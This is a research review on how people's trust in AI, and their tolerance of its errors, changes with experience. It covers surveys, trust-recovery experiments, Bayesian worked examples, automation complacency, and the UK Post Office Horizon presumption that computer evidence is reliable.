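The newest articles in Zehnle's dataset date from 2023, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Because experiments take months or years to reach print, most of those in the "from 2020" group must have taken place before the launch, so the drop in reluctance can't be mainly due to chatbot use. *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Valenzuela's business school, Esade, that shares its title with the research paper, says resistance has declined "especially since 2022", when tools like ChatGPT appeared. The published results don't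 support that date, because they put everything from 2020 onwards into one group. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*, invite other researchers to submit new effect sizes, which could eventually extend the data to the years after ChatGPT's launch.

In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) measured change more directly by asking people in Switzerland the same questions before and after the boom. They surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, weighting both samples to represent the adult population. Respondents considered seven decisions that an AI might make, including setting an insurance premium, approving a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job and releasing a prisoner. For each one, they rated how acceptable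 it would be for an AI to decide and chose the division of labour between human and machine that they thought best.

Acceptance of AI fell. Averaged over the seven decisions, the share of answers rating AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%, and the share rating it "definitely acceptable" fell from 13.1% to 10.5%. Support for leaving the decision to humans with no AI involvement rose from 18.0% to 25.5%. Most people still wanted humans and AI to work together in some way, though that share also fell, from 72% to 67%.

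Both surveys asked identical questions about the same tasks, and the researchers' approach didn't change, which rules out some of the explanations that complicate the meta-analyses. AI systems had improved between the surveys, which should have made people more accepting if only quality mattered. But news coverage of AI had also grown enormously, and the surveys can't separate the effect of using chatbots from the effect of reading about them. By the second survey, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. Acceptance stayed fairly stable among people with university degrees but fell among those with less education. Among women it fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, and among men only for loans.

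The Swiss result and the meta-analyses can both be right. Baumann and colleagues asked about decisions with serious consequences, several of them moral, and had the AI make the decision. Li and colleagues found that people were less accepting of AI in moral tasks (by 0.20) and when it acted instead of advising (by 0.34). Using a chatbot may leave someone more impressed by what AI can do and also more worried about letting it decide who gets out of prison. The Swiss surveys also didn't measure how people would react to a mistake.

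Experiments with chatbots have tended to find little difference in how people treat AI and human advisers when they only judge answers or take advice on a quiz. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects, then received advice from one of OpenAI's GPT models and could change their answers. The weight they gave the advice didn't depend significantly on whether they were told it came from an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert", or on whether it was correct. If the students couldn't tell good advice from bad, the experiment couldn't measure their tolerance for errors.

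*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people evaluated answers to factual and opinion-based economic questions. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

Other researchers have repeated the older designs with language models instead of people. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), every model tested gave higher trust ratings to human experts than to algorithms when asked directly. The average gap ranged from about 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 for Llama 3 70B. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to trust an algorithm or an expert may therefore get an answer that leans towards the expert. The ratings are not evidence of whether people have changed, because the models learned from text written over many years.

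A preference for human advice reappears when people have to act on it themselves. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes research comparing bystanders, who evaluate human or AI output, with decision-makers, who choose whether to follow a recommendation. Bystanders showed no significant preference, while decision-makers generally preferred human advice. Zehnle's recent experiments show the same split, with about zero average preference in people's judgements but a remaining bias against AI in their behaviour. For example, a traveller may think an AI's itinerary is as good as a travel agent's but still want the agent's before paying for the flights.

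## How does a user's tolerance change with repeated use?

A mistake on the first day with a new AI tool is a better reason to stop using it than the same mistake after months of good answers. Experiments that follow people over several sessions partly support this. Trust falls after an error and usually recovers once the tool is right again. But researchers disagree about whether early or late errors reduce trust more, and they have rarely followed anyone for longer than two weeks.

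### What one error should change

Suppose a lawyer starts using an AI tool that looks up the dates of court rulings, and she can check every answer. She thinks the tool is either sound and gets 1% of dates wrong, or faulty and gets 30% wrong. Before using it, she thinks there is a 5% chance that it is faulty.

The first date is wrong. Out of 10,000 tools that fit her description, 500 would be faulty, and 150 of those would get the first date wrong. The other 9,500 would be sound, and 95 of those would get it wrong. So 150 of the 245 tools that fail on first use are faulty, or about 61%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

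chance of a faulty tool after one error = (0.05 × 0.30) ÷ (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.61

Now suppose the tool gets 20 dates right before it makes the same error. A sound tool would get 20 in a row right about 82% of the time, and a faulty one only about 0.08% of the time. After the 20 correct dates, the chance that her tool is faulty falls from 5% to about 0.005%, and the error then raises it only to about 0.15%.

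She should also respond differently to the two errors. After an error on first use, she should expect about a 19% chance that the next date is wrong, compared with about 1% after an error that follows 20 correct dates. If a paralegal would get 5% of the dates wrong, she should switch to the paralegal after the early error but keep the tool after the late one. Her standards are the same in both cases, but by the twenty-first date she knows much more about the tool.

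With these numbers, each error multiplies the odds that the tool is faulty by 30, and every two correct answers roughly halve them, so it takes about ten correct answers to cancel one error. The order doesn't affect her final estimate, since an error followed by 20 correct dates also leaves the chance that the tool is faulty at 0.15%. An early error should therefore reduce a user's trust more at the time than a late one would, but the effect should fade if they keep using the tool.

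Many people won't keep using the tool. A user who quits at 61% never sees the 20 correct answers that follow. People who still use a tool after a year are partly those who happened to see few errors at the start, so their tolerance is poor evidence of how new users will react.

The calculation assumes that the lawyer has the two error rates right, that one error doesn't make another more likely, that she notices every error, and that the tool never changes. These assumptions often don't hold for real users. For example, someone who has stopped checking will count some wrong answers as right.

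The assumption that the tool never changes matters most for chatbots, because developers replace the underlying models every few months. If the lawyer treats a new version as a new tool, her estimate of the chance of a fault returns to 5%, and one error raises it to 61% again. If she thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the update has given her a new tool, an error straight after it raises her estimate to about 13%, compared with 0.15% if she assumes the tool hasn't changed.

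A user who wrongly assumes that a tool can't change has the opposite problem. After 100 correct answers, by the same arithmetic, it would take twelve errors in a row to make a fault more likely than not. Most people would sensibly drop the assumption long before then, but a long record of correct answers can still delay them.

### Does an early mistake do lasting damage?

*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 people through three sessions in a week. In each session, participants searched twice for the one house out of 12 that met somebody's requirements, such as a maximum rent, and they could ask an automated adviser for a suggestion. The adviser was either right both times in a session or wrong both times. The study tested all eight possible orders of good and bad sessions, with about 25 people in each. Participants filled in a trust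 questionnaire at the end of every session.

One study concluded that first impressions matter. People whose adviser was right only in the first session reported more trust, averaged over the three sessions, than people whose adviser was right only in the last. The first group's average trust also didn't differ significantly from that of people whose adviser was wrong in the first session but right in the other two, despite the latter group receiving twice as much good advice.

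Averaging trust over the sessions, however, exaggerates the importance of the first one. Suppose a user's trust equals the share of sessions so far in which the adviser was right. If the adviser is right only in the first of three sessions, trust is 100%, then 50%, then 33%, for an average of 61%. If it is right only in the last, the average is 11%. If it is wrong in the first session and right in the next two, the average is 39%. This user weighs every session equally, but the averages would suggest that first impressions count for more.

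A better test is whether people asked for advice at the start of the third session, before seeing any of that session's suggestions. The following figures are calculated from the published shares for the eight groups.

| Advice in sessions 1 and 2 | People | Asked for advice on the very first task | Asked at the start of session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 51 | 73% | 75% |
| Wrong, then right | 52 | 69% | 65% |
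| Right, then wrong | 50 | 70% | 58% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 48 | 63% | 48% |

A good first session did not visibly protect the adviser against a drop in use. Use fell more among people who had seen it go from right to wrong than among those who had seen it go from wrong to right, although the difference could easily be chance. Bad sessions lowered use, while good ones barely raised it. The groups were small and the figures are noisy. The bottom row combines two groups with the same history, but 33% of one group asked for advice, compared with 63% of the other.

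Trust also recovered among people whose adviser started badly and then improved, rising after the second session and again after the third. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that these people may have thought the adviser was learning. Every suggestion in a bad session was wrong, so the recovery is impressive, but the experiment can't show how people react to a single error in an otherwise good record.

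In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine they were military operators or social media moderators and to work through 14 images with an AI classifier. For most participants, the classifier made one mistake, on the first image, on the last, or at a random point. A control group saw no mistakes. Every mistake was a false alarm, in which the AI flagged something harmless as dangerous. The researchers had first asked 117 other people which false alarms were severe. Participants rated their trust once, after the last image.

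Both the timing and the severity of the mistake affected trust. Freel and colleagues warn in particular about recency bias, the tendency to give recent events more weight. A company could exploit it by arranging a classifier's results so that a session ends with good ones.

The Bayesian calculation predicts no such effect. Someone who started with the lawyer's beliefs and saw one error in 14 answers would put the chance of a fault at about 1.7%, whether the error came first or last. But an error on the last image is still fresh in people's minds when they fill in the questionnaire, while an error on the first is followed by 13 correct answers. If the researchers had asked again a week later, the difference might have disappeared.

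By contrast, Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, a summary of research on the timing of AI errors, reports that early mistakes reduce users' confidence more than later ones, even if the AI is accurate afterwards, and that users generally forgive mistakes late in a session. Older experiments with robots also produced conflicting results. Freel and colleagues cite one in which trust was lowest when the robot failed at the end of a task, and another in which severe errors damaged trust more at the beginning.

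Some of this conflict probably comes from measuring trust at different times. An early error can cause the largest immediate drop in trust and leave the most time for recovery, so early errors may look worse than late ones if researchers ask right after each error, but less harmful if they ask only once at the end. A company that wants to keep new customers should care about the immediate drop, because a customer who leaves won't see the tool improve. An employer whose staff have to use a tool every day can care more about what they think of it a month later.

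### How quickly does trust return?

In the summer of 2021, researchers in Vienna followed 171 people for seven working days. Each day the participants studied a text about new technology and took a five-question quiz, and an assistant recommended which passages to read. The researchers chose these passages themselves, though the participants believed software did. For 82 of the participants, the assistant recommended the wrong passages on the fourth day and the right ones on the other six days.

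On the fourth day, average trust was 74 out of 100 among people who had received the bad recommendation and 87 among everyone else. On the fifth day, after one good recommendation, trust in the first group rose to 85 among those who had received an explanation of the fault and 80 among those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. These participants recovered most of their trust after one good recommendation, whereas in the lawyer's case it takes about ten correct answers to cancel one error.

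They may have had good reason to, because the explanation included an assurance that the fault had been fixed, which would make the earlier error a poor guide to the future. People who received no explanation may never have seriously suspected that the assistant was bad, and someone who starts with less doubt than the lawyer should react less to an error. The questionnaire may also have made recovery look faster than it was. For one question, participants estimated the percentage of the time the assistant had performed exactly as instructed, and they could have answered by thinking only about that day's recommendation.

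In interviews after the experiment, some participants said the fault hadn't particularly bothered them, and some were forgiving because the assistant was automated. Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, found that people treated machines more harshly. But the researchers interviewed only volunteers, and participants who had lost patience with the assistant were probably less likely to volunteer.

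The most direct evidence that experience increases tolerance comes from *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from Eindhoven University of Technology. One of its experiments compared early and late errors in a series of legal decisions. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), at the same university, also studied this question in *The Trust Recovery Journey*. In another of the thesis's experiments, people planned deliveries with an AI's help in four sessions over two weeks, while the AI's performance changed. The thesis also includes interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years.

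The thesis concludes that people became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with an AI system, and that this was not always appropriate. Participants didn't always adjust well when the AI's performance changed, and some early experiences anchored their behaviour, so they relied on it too much or too little for a time. For example, a delivery planner who has a good first week with an AI may keep accepting its routes after they get worse.

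Trust and reliance also changed differently over time in the Eindhoven studies. A planner might therefore report full confidence in the AI again but still overrule its routes, or follow its routes again but still doubt them. Because the Vienna results rest on trust ratings, they are limited as evidence of how reliance changes.

People's attitudes before they use a system seem to matter for a long time. In *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025), 53 people looked for soldiers in photographs in five sessions, two days apart. They made a first decision, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They rated their trust in the AI before the first photograph and after every ten.

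The researchers then trained statistical models to predict the ratings from the second session onwards. One version of their best model explained about 70% of the variation. Without the rating from before the first photograph, it explained only 52%. Removing the number of times the AI had just disagreed with the participant lowered the figure by less than two percentage points. People's trust in the AI before they had seen it do anything predicted their later trust better than what happened while they used it.

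This evidence that experience changes little is weaker than it sounds, because the participants had few chances to learn from errors. They didn't find out during a session whether the AI had been right, and a third of the design gave people only their place in a ranking the next day. The first rating also reflects how a person uses a seven-point scale. Someone who never gives a 7 will still avoid it in the fifth session, however good the AI is. The experiment does show why researchers need to measure the same person several times, because otherwise they can mistake a lasting difference between two people for a change in one of them.

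### Are some mistakes worse than others?

A user can learn more about a tool from some errors than from others, though the lawyer treated them all as equally informative. An error is more informative the more often faulty tools make it compared with sound ones. A calculator that gets 2 + 2 wrong is almost certainly broken, because working calculators never do that.

Generative AI is harder to judge in this way because capable systems sometimes fail at things that people find easy, such as counting the letters in a word. Researchers call this uneven pattern a jagged frontier. A chatbot that miscounts letters may still be good at summarising a long contract, though a person who couldn't count letters would probably be bad at it.

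*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, the experiment in which people bid to use an AI tool, tested whether users make this inference anyway. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram. Some saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complex. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, as earlier work on predictive models had suggested. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

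One possible reason is that the pattern was easy to see. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so participants could learn that the tool failed on simple diagrams and predict what it would do next. The researchers suggest that people may not mind a tool's strange weaknesses as long as they know what they are. If so, experience should help users more when a chatbot always fails at the same things than when its failures seem random.

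Some evidence suggested that easy-task errors did matter. They lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more than hard-task errors did, and a follow-up analysis suggested that they may reduce bids among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. Perhaps people who follow the subject already know that AI makes strange mistakes. The researchers hadn't planned the follow-up analysis in advance, though, so its result needs testing in a new experiment.

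Participants' bids also fell less as errors increased than the average payoff did. A successful diagram paid 50 cents. Someone who cared only about the average payoff and expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration would have bid 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five. The actual bids fell only from 27 to 21 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions in the paid tasks, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's. Still, they seem to have started out too cautious and then responded too little to the errors they saw.

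Findings about earlier AI systems may not apply to tools that produce whole documents or diagrams. In 2023, Dhuliawala and colleagues studied how trust recovers after an AI gives bad advice on multiple-choice trivia and mathematics problems. An error in those tasks is a single wrong option, whereas an error in a generated report may be one false sentence among hundreds of true ones, and the user may have to decide whether to correct the report or discard it.

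Users also have to decide whether something is an error. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people revise their beliefs when they don't know how an AI arrives at its recommendations. They showed 377 Americans up to 160 photographs of faces each. Participants estimated the probability that the person pictured was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could then change their estimate.

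Under Bayes' rule, people who are unsure should usually change their estimates the most. Suppose the AI is three times as likely to say "over 21" about someone over 21 as about someone under 21. A participant who thought there was a 50% chance that the person was over 21 should move to 75%, while one who started at 5% should move only to about 14%. The participants instead moved furthest when the AI contradicted something they were nearly sure of, less when they were undecided, and hardly at all when it confirmed a confident estimate. A flexible version of Bayes' rule predicted their average answers less accurately than two non-Bayesian rules, in which people shift part of the way towards a belief that fits the recommendation.

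The pattern held in different parts of the experiment, so practice didn't remove it. It also held among participants who had learned the AI's accuracy beforehand.

Kovach and colleagues measured beliefs about the faces, so their results don't directly show how people revise their opinion of a tool. But they reveal a problem that the lawyer, who could check every date, didn't have. When an AI contradicts a user who is 95% sure, the user has reason to think the AI is wrong, but the participants tended to move toward its answer instead. People who do this with a chatbot may partly accept its errors without counting them against it, and so seem to tolerate mistakes that they don't believe it made.

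### Ten months with a favourite chatbot

The multi-session experiments lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and the experiment with 14 images took about 14 minutes. One reason the experiments are short is that participants drop out. The Vienna researchers planned one quiz a week for seven weeks, but only 13 of the 75 people in their pilot study finished, so they shortened the experiment to seven days and changed how they paid participants.

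WRKdefined, a podcast network, describes a much longer study that surveyed more than 1,000 Americans in six waves over ten months. Participants became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to share information with it. The decline was pronounced for personal activities, but willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable.

WRKdefined does not name the researchers in its podcast summary, but the study is probably a panel run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany. IWM's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* lists willingness to delegate tasks and disclose information among the project's main interests. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) describes an American sample surveyed every two months from September 2024 to July 2025. The podcast summary is the only evidence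 for the decline, and it gives no figures, so the size of the decline is unknown.

The panel in Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* also shrank by 57%, from 1,007 participants in the first wave to 434 in the sixth. If enthusiasts were more likely to drop out, average willingness would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each person's answers only with that person's earlier ones, as Ehrhardt does in an analysis of trust, but they still can't tell how the people who left would have changed. The sample also can't represent Americans in general, because it consisted mainly of people who already used AI.

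In *Handing over the Pen?*, Luther and Kimmerle asked people what they would like to delegate to AI, which may differ from what they actually delegated. Participants in the first wave chose, on a four-point scale, how much AI assistance they would want with each of eight personal and professional writing tasks. Someone might say in July that they wanted less help than they had wanted in September, and still use a chatbot more often because it had become part of their email program.

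WRKdefined's summary interprets the decline as calibration, meaning that people learned where AI was useful and adjusted their reliance to match. That is possible, but the researchers would have to compare people's willingness to delegate each task with how well AI performed it to show this. Someone may stop asking a chatbot to write letters to a friend because they want the letters to be their own, even if they think it writes them well. Errors also don't obviously explain a decline concentrated in personal tasks, because a mistake in a work document will often do more harm than one in a private letter.

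The tools also changed during the study. Participants answered questions about their favourite AI, and developers released new models throughout those ten months. Someone who named the same chatbot in all six waves may have used several systems under that name, each with its own weaknesses to learn.

Ehrhardt's analysis of the panel comes closer to measuring error tolerance. It tests whether people's later trust depends on how useful and how creepy they find their favourite AI, and whether losses reduce trust more than gains increase it. If they do, a user who has as many good months as bad ones with a chatbot could still end up trusting it less than at the start.

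## Do experienced users forgive errors or stop noticing them?

Suppose an office complains about its AI tool every day in January and hardly at all by December. The staff may have become more forgiving, but the tool may also have improved, or the staff may have stopped finding its mistakes. The number of complaints depends on all three:

complaints = errors made × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors that people complain about

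Only the last factor has anything to do with tolerance, and a manager who sees only the total can't tell which factor has changed.

A nurse shows automation complacency if she stops checking the drug doses a program calculates because they have usually been right, even if every dose is correct. If the program then gives a dose ten times too high and she administers it, she shows automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation that is wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call this an error of commission and distinguish it from an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

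### How a better system can let more errors through

A hypothetical system makes 100 errors in every 1,000 outputs. Its users check 80% of the outputs at random, and a check always catches the error. The developer then cuts the errors to 30 per 1,000, and the users, who now see few mistakes, check only 10%.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 30 |
| Outputs checked | 800 | 100 |
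| Errors found | 80 | 3 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 27 |

The system makes 30 errors instead of 100, but users now miss 27 of them, up from 20. Users who complain about every error they find would complain 3 times instead of 80, even though their tolerance hasn't changed. To keep missed errors at 20, they would have to keep checking a third of the outputs.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a check always catches the error. If a check catches only 80% of errors, 36 slip through before the improvement and about 28 after it. The numbers before and after are equal at a catch rate of about 91%. Checking less often does less harm when people are bad at spotting errors.

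Experienced users also choose which outputs to check. If they know where the system tends to fail, the 10% they check could easily contain a third of the errors, in which case they would miss no more errors than before. But the developer may have fixed the obvious errors first, which would make the remaining 30 harder to spot.

Checking less can be sensible. Suppose a check takes one minute and a missed error wastes 20 minutes later. When 10% of outputs are wrong, a check saves two minutes on average, so it is worth doing. When 3% are wrong, it saves only 36 seconds, so the user would do better to stop checking and accept the errors. That reasoning fails when a missed error harms someone other than the person who skipped the check, as with the nurse and her patient.

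### Watching a machine that is usually right

Much of the early research on complacency concerned aviation. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people manually steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel, and step in when an automated engine monitor missed a fault. After about 20 minutes, they were much worse at catching the monitor's failures if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the engines caught the failures well. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended partly on how busy people divided their attention.

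A later review, published in 2016 by Lyell and Coiera and quoted by Kahn and colleagues, also found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has had months of good answers from a chatbot may be in a similar position to the people using consistently accurate automation, although the early experiments lasted hours at most.

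People can also miss a decline in quality. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) asked 131 people to classify abstract shapes or judge whether images were real or fake, using advice that the researchers had written but attributed to an AI. The advice was right 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, before it improved again. The trust and distrust that people reported did not change substantially when accuracy fell to 75%, and changed clearly only after the further drops. Once the advice improved, people did as well with it as they had before the decline, which suggests that they were using it just as much.

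Warning people did little good. Peters and Scharlau told some participants to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice. This group gave the same answer as the AI in 44% of cases where it was wrong, compared with 46% for everyone else, and did no better overall. The researchers note that chatbots often carry a similar disclaimer. They also cite an experiment in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen throughout did reduce over-reliance, so a single warning at the start may be too easy to forget.

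### Does knowing more about AI help?

Experience could reduce complacency if it taught people when to doubt a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and France. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on experience, familiarity and a short quiz.

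One study tested the hypothesis that people with a little background rely on AI the most, because beginners often overestimate what they know. The results broadly fit. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

The drop in switching at the highest background scores is smaller than it looks. The published coefficients imply that the 16% estimate is for a perfect score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86. At that score, the estimate is about 19%, close to the figure for people with no background. The fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so most were in the range where switching rose with background. The simple averages, however, peaked earlier, near the typical score.

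Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because the estimates combine rounds in which the AI was right with rounds in which it was wrong, and a person who switches to a correct answer has used the AI well. And because Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at a single point in time, they can't show that anyone became more careful by learning about AI.

Kahn and colleagues used the same task but separated good advice from bad. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets scored higher on AI background, averaging 0.41 compared with 0.25 for the public. They followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. But they rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials compared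 with 45.1%.

These percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of all trials, whether the advice was right or wrong. Looking only at wrong advice and adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. The number of trials behind the rejection figures is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it probably includes many in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer and there was nothing to reject. If the researchers counted those trials as rejections of correct advice, the near-identical rates are weak evidence about algorithm aversion.

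Experience with AI doesn't seem to explain the cadets' advantage. In the adjusted analysis, background in AI had no detectable effect on whether people followed wrong advice. The cadets correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the public, but their greater skill didn't account for the difference either. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may have helped, though they say they can't prove it. They surveyed the cadets in 2025 and the public in 2022, and AI became much more common in between.

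### Do people check as much as they say?

Most chatbot users say they check the answers they get. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month, and 94.7% reported checking some of the time. Only 14 said they always checked, and 39 said they never did. In *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% of users said they compared AI outputs with other sources. The share was 91.5% among people who had trouble with AI's reliability and 80.8% among the rest. If doubt prompts people to check, a long run of good answers should lead them to check less.

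People may overstate how carefully they check AI output. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online, nearly all of them in Germany, Switzerland or Austria, using mostly open-ended questions. Among those who used chatbots, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. But some of the people who claimed to verify everything also admitted relying uncritically on AI summaries. They may not have thought of a summary as something that needs checking. Errors in summaries are easy to miss because people usually ask for a summary to avoid reading the original.

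Ryser and colleagues found this contradiction in people's own answers and did not observe their behaviour. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) tracked how people used the references in chatbot answers. ChatGPT's users engaged with references the most, but even they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was high, even with systems whose references were less accurate. Some users may have known the answer already or checked it elsewhere, so the click rates probably understate how much people checked.

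Features meant to help people decide what to check can also lead them not to check at all. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users about labels showing a chatbot's confidence in its answer. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

Some people seem to tolerate AI errors only because they don't know they are getting them. In the American survey, 19% of people said they had received no false or inaccurate answers in the past 30 days. Some of them had probably asked easy questions, but others had probably received errors and believed them. Two people in Ryser and colleagues' survey would have looked tolerant of errors before they took it, but they seem to have learned about hallucinations from the survey itself. "Now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure," one wrote. The other had used ChatGPT to summarise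 a lot of texts and wondered whether to stop using it altogether.

Other long-term users describe the opposite habit. Participants in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) said they assumed output was wrong until they had checked it. One opened several chatbots at once and compared their answers. Another stopped using them to find research papers after getting too many fake ones, because sorting through the results could take longer than an ordinary search. Only one person in the sample avoided language models entirely. If these accounts are accurate, most participants noticed errors, kept using the tools and changed what they used them for, much like the driver in Wiesbaden who started checking a second traffic service.

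### When courts presumed that the computer was right

Organisations can make it standard practice not to check automated systems. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people and involved the US Patriot missile system. The system's automated tracking and identification had failed, and the established practice was to default to the automated settings.

The British legal system made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. Post Office branches used accounting software called Horizon, which was supplied by Fujitsu and was not AI. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office prosecuted the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon.

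The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes how courts in England and Wales stopped requiring proof that a computer was working. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone using a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing this requirement. Since 2000, courts have assumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

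The new rule extended an old one. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) quotes the old rule's classic form, that without contrary evidence "the courts will presume that mechanical instruments were in order". As computers became ordinary, the law went from requiring proof that they worked to assuming it, much as people might stop checking a familiar tool. But familiarity wasn't the only reason. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted section 69 repealed, and that one concern was that prosecutions could fail on a technicality.

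Defendants can challenge the presumption that the software worked properly. If they show that it may have been faulty, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that it was working. Subpostmasters had great difficulty showing a possible fault because they could see only an unexplained shortfall, while the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the system and the records that might have revealed the cause.

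Even a very reliable system can be poor evidence against a particular person. If a chain of 10,000 shops used accounting software that wrongly reported missing money at one shop in every 1,000 each month, it would falsely implicate ten managers a month. If ten other managers stole money that month, half of the managers it implicated would be innocent, even though the software was right about 99.9% of the shops.

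The courts didn't accept that Horizon had made any errors, so this was neither tolerance nor normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a fault they know about. Subpostmasters protested that the figures were wrong, but without technical evidence their protests carried little weight. But the presumption doesn't excuse the people who brought the cases. Green argues that the harshness of the law makes them more culpable, because they knew or should have known what it would do to defendants. De Silva, in *Post Office scandal*, describes the presumption as one of many reasons for the wrongful prosecutions.

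Hundreds of subpostmasters have since had their convictions quashed, but reform of the presumption has been slow. The government at first said it had no plans to review the rule, according to Computer Weekly's *Government has no plans to review controversial court rules on computer evidence*. In January 2025 it asked for evidence to be submitted by April, but in September 2026 it was still saying on its website that a summary of the responses would follow "in due course". GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that the House of Lords has debated an amendment to the rule, and that the minister Lord Stockwood said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". The Department for Work and Pensions, which prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters separately, had still not finished reviewing those cases in July 2026, according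 to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

The UK government proposes that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but exclude breathalyser readings and material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. Probable Futures, a group of academics who responded to the call for evidence, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated because the criminal justice system now uses AI whose outputs are inherently uncertain. Both rules depend on whether the computer was operating properly. A language model that invents a detail in a crime report may be operating as designed, so a court would also need to know how often the model invents details.

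## Why has distrust of AI grown as its use has spread?

Americans use AI more than they did five years ago, and they worry about it more. In *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, Tangermann (2026) concludes from a Pew Research Center poll that "the more people see of AI, the less they trust it". The poll doesn't support this claim well, because most of the rise in concern came in a few months of 2023 and the poll question doesn't mention trust.

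Since 2021, Pew has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The percentages in the table come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| Survey | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
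|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18 | 37 | 31 | 41 |
| December 2022 | 15 | 38 | 29 | 43 |
| July–August 2023 | 10 | 52 | 42 | 59 |
| August 2024 | 11 | 51 | 39 | 56 |
| June 2025 | 10 | 50 | 47 | 52 |
| June 2026 | 9 | 52 | 55 | 47 |

The Pew Research Center (2026) question was worded slightly differently in 2021, but the 2021 and 2022 results are so close that the change probably made little difference.

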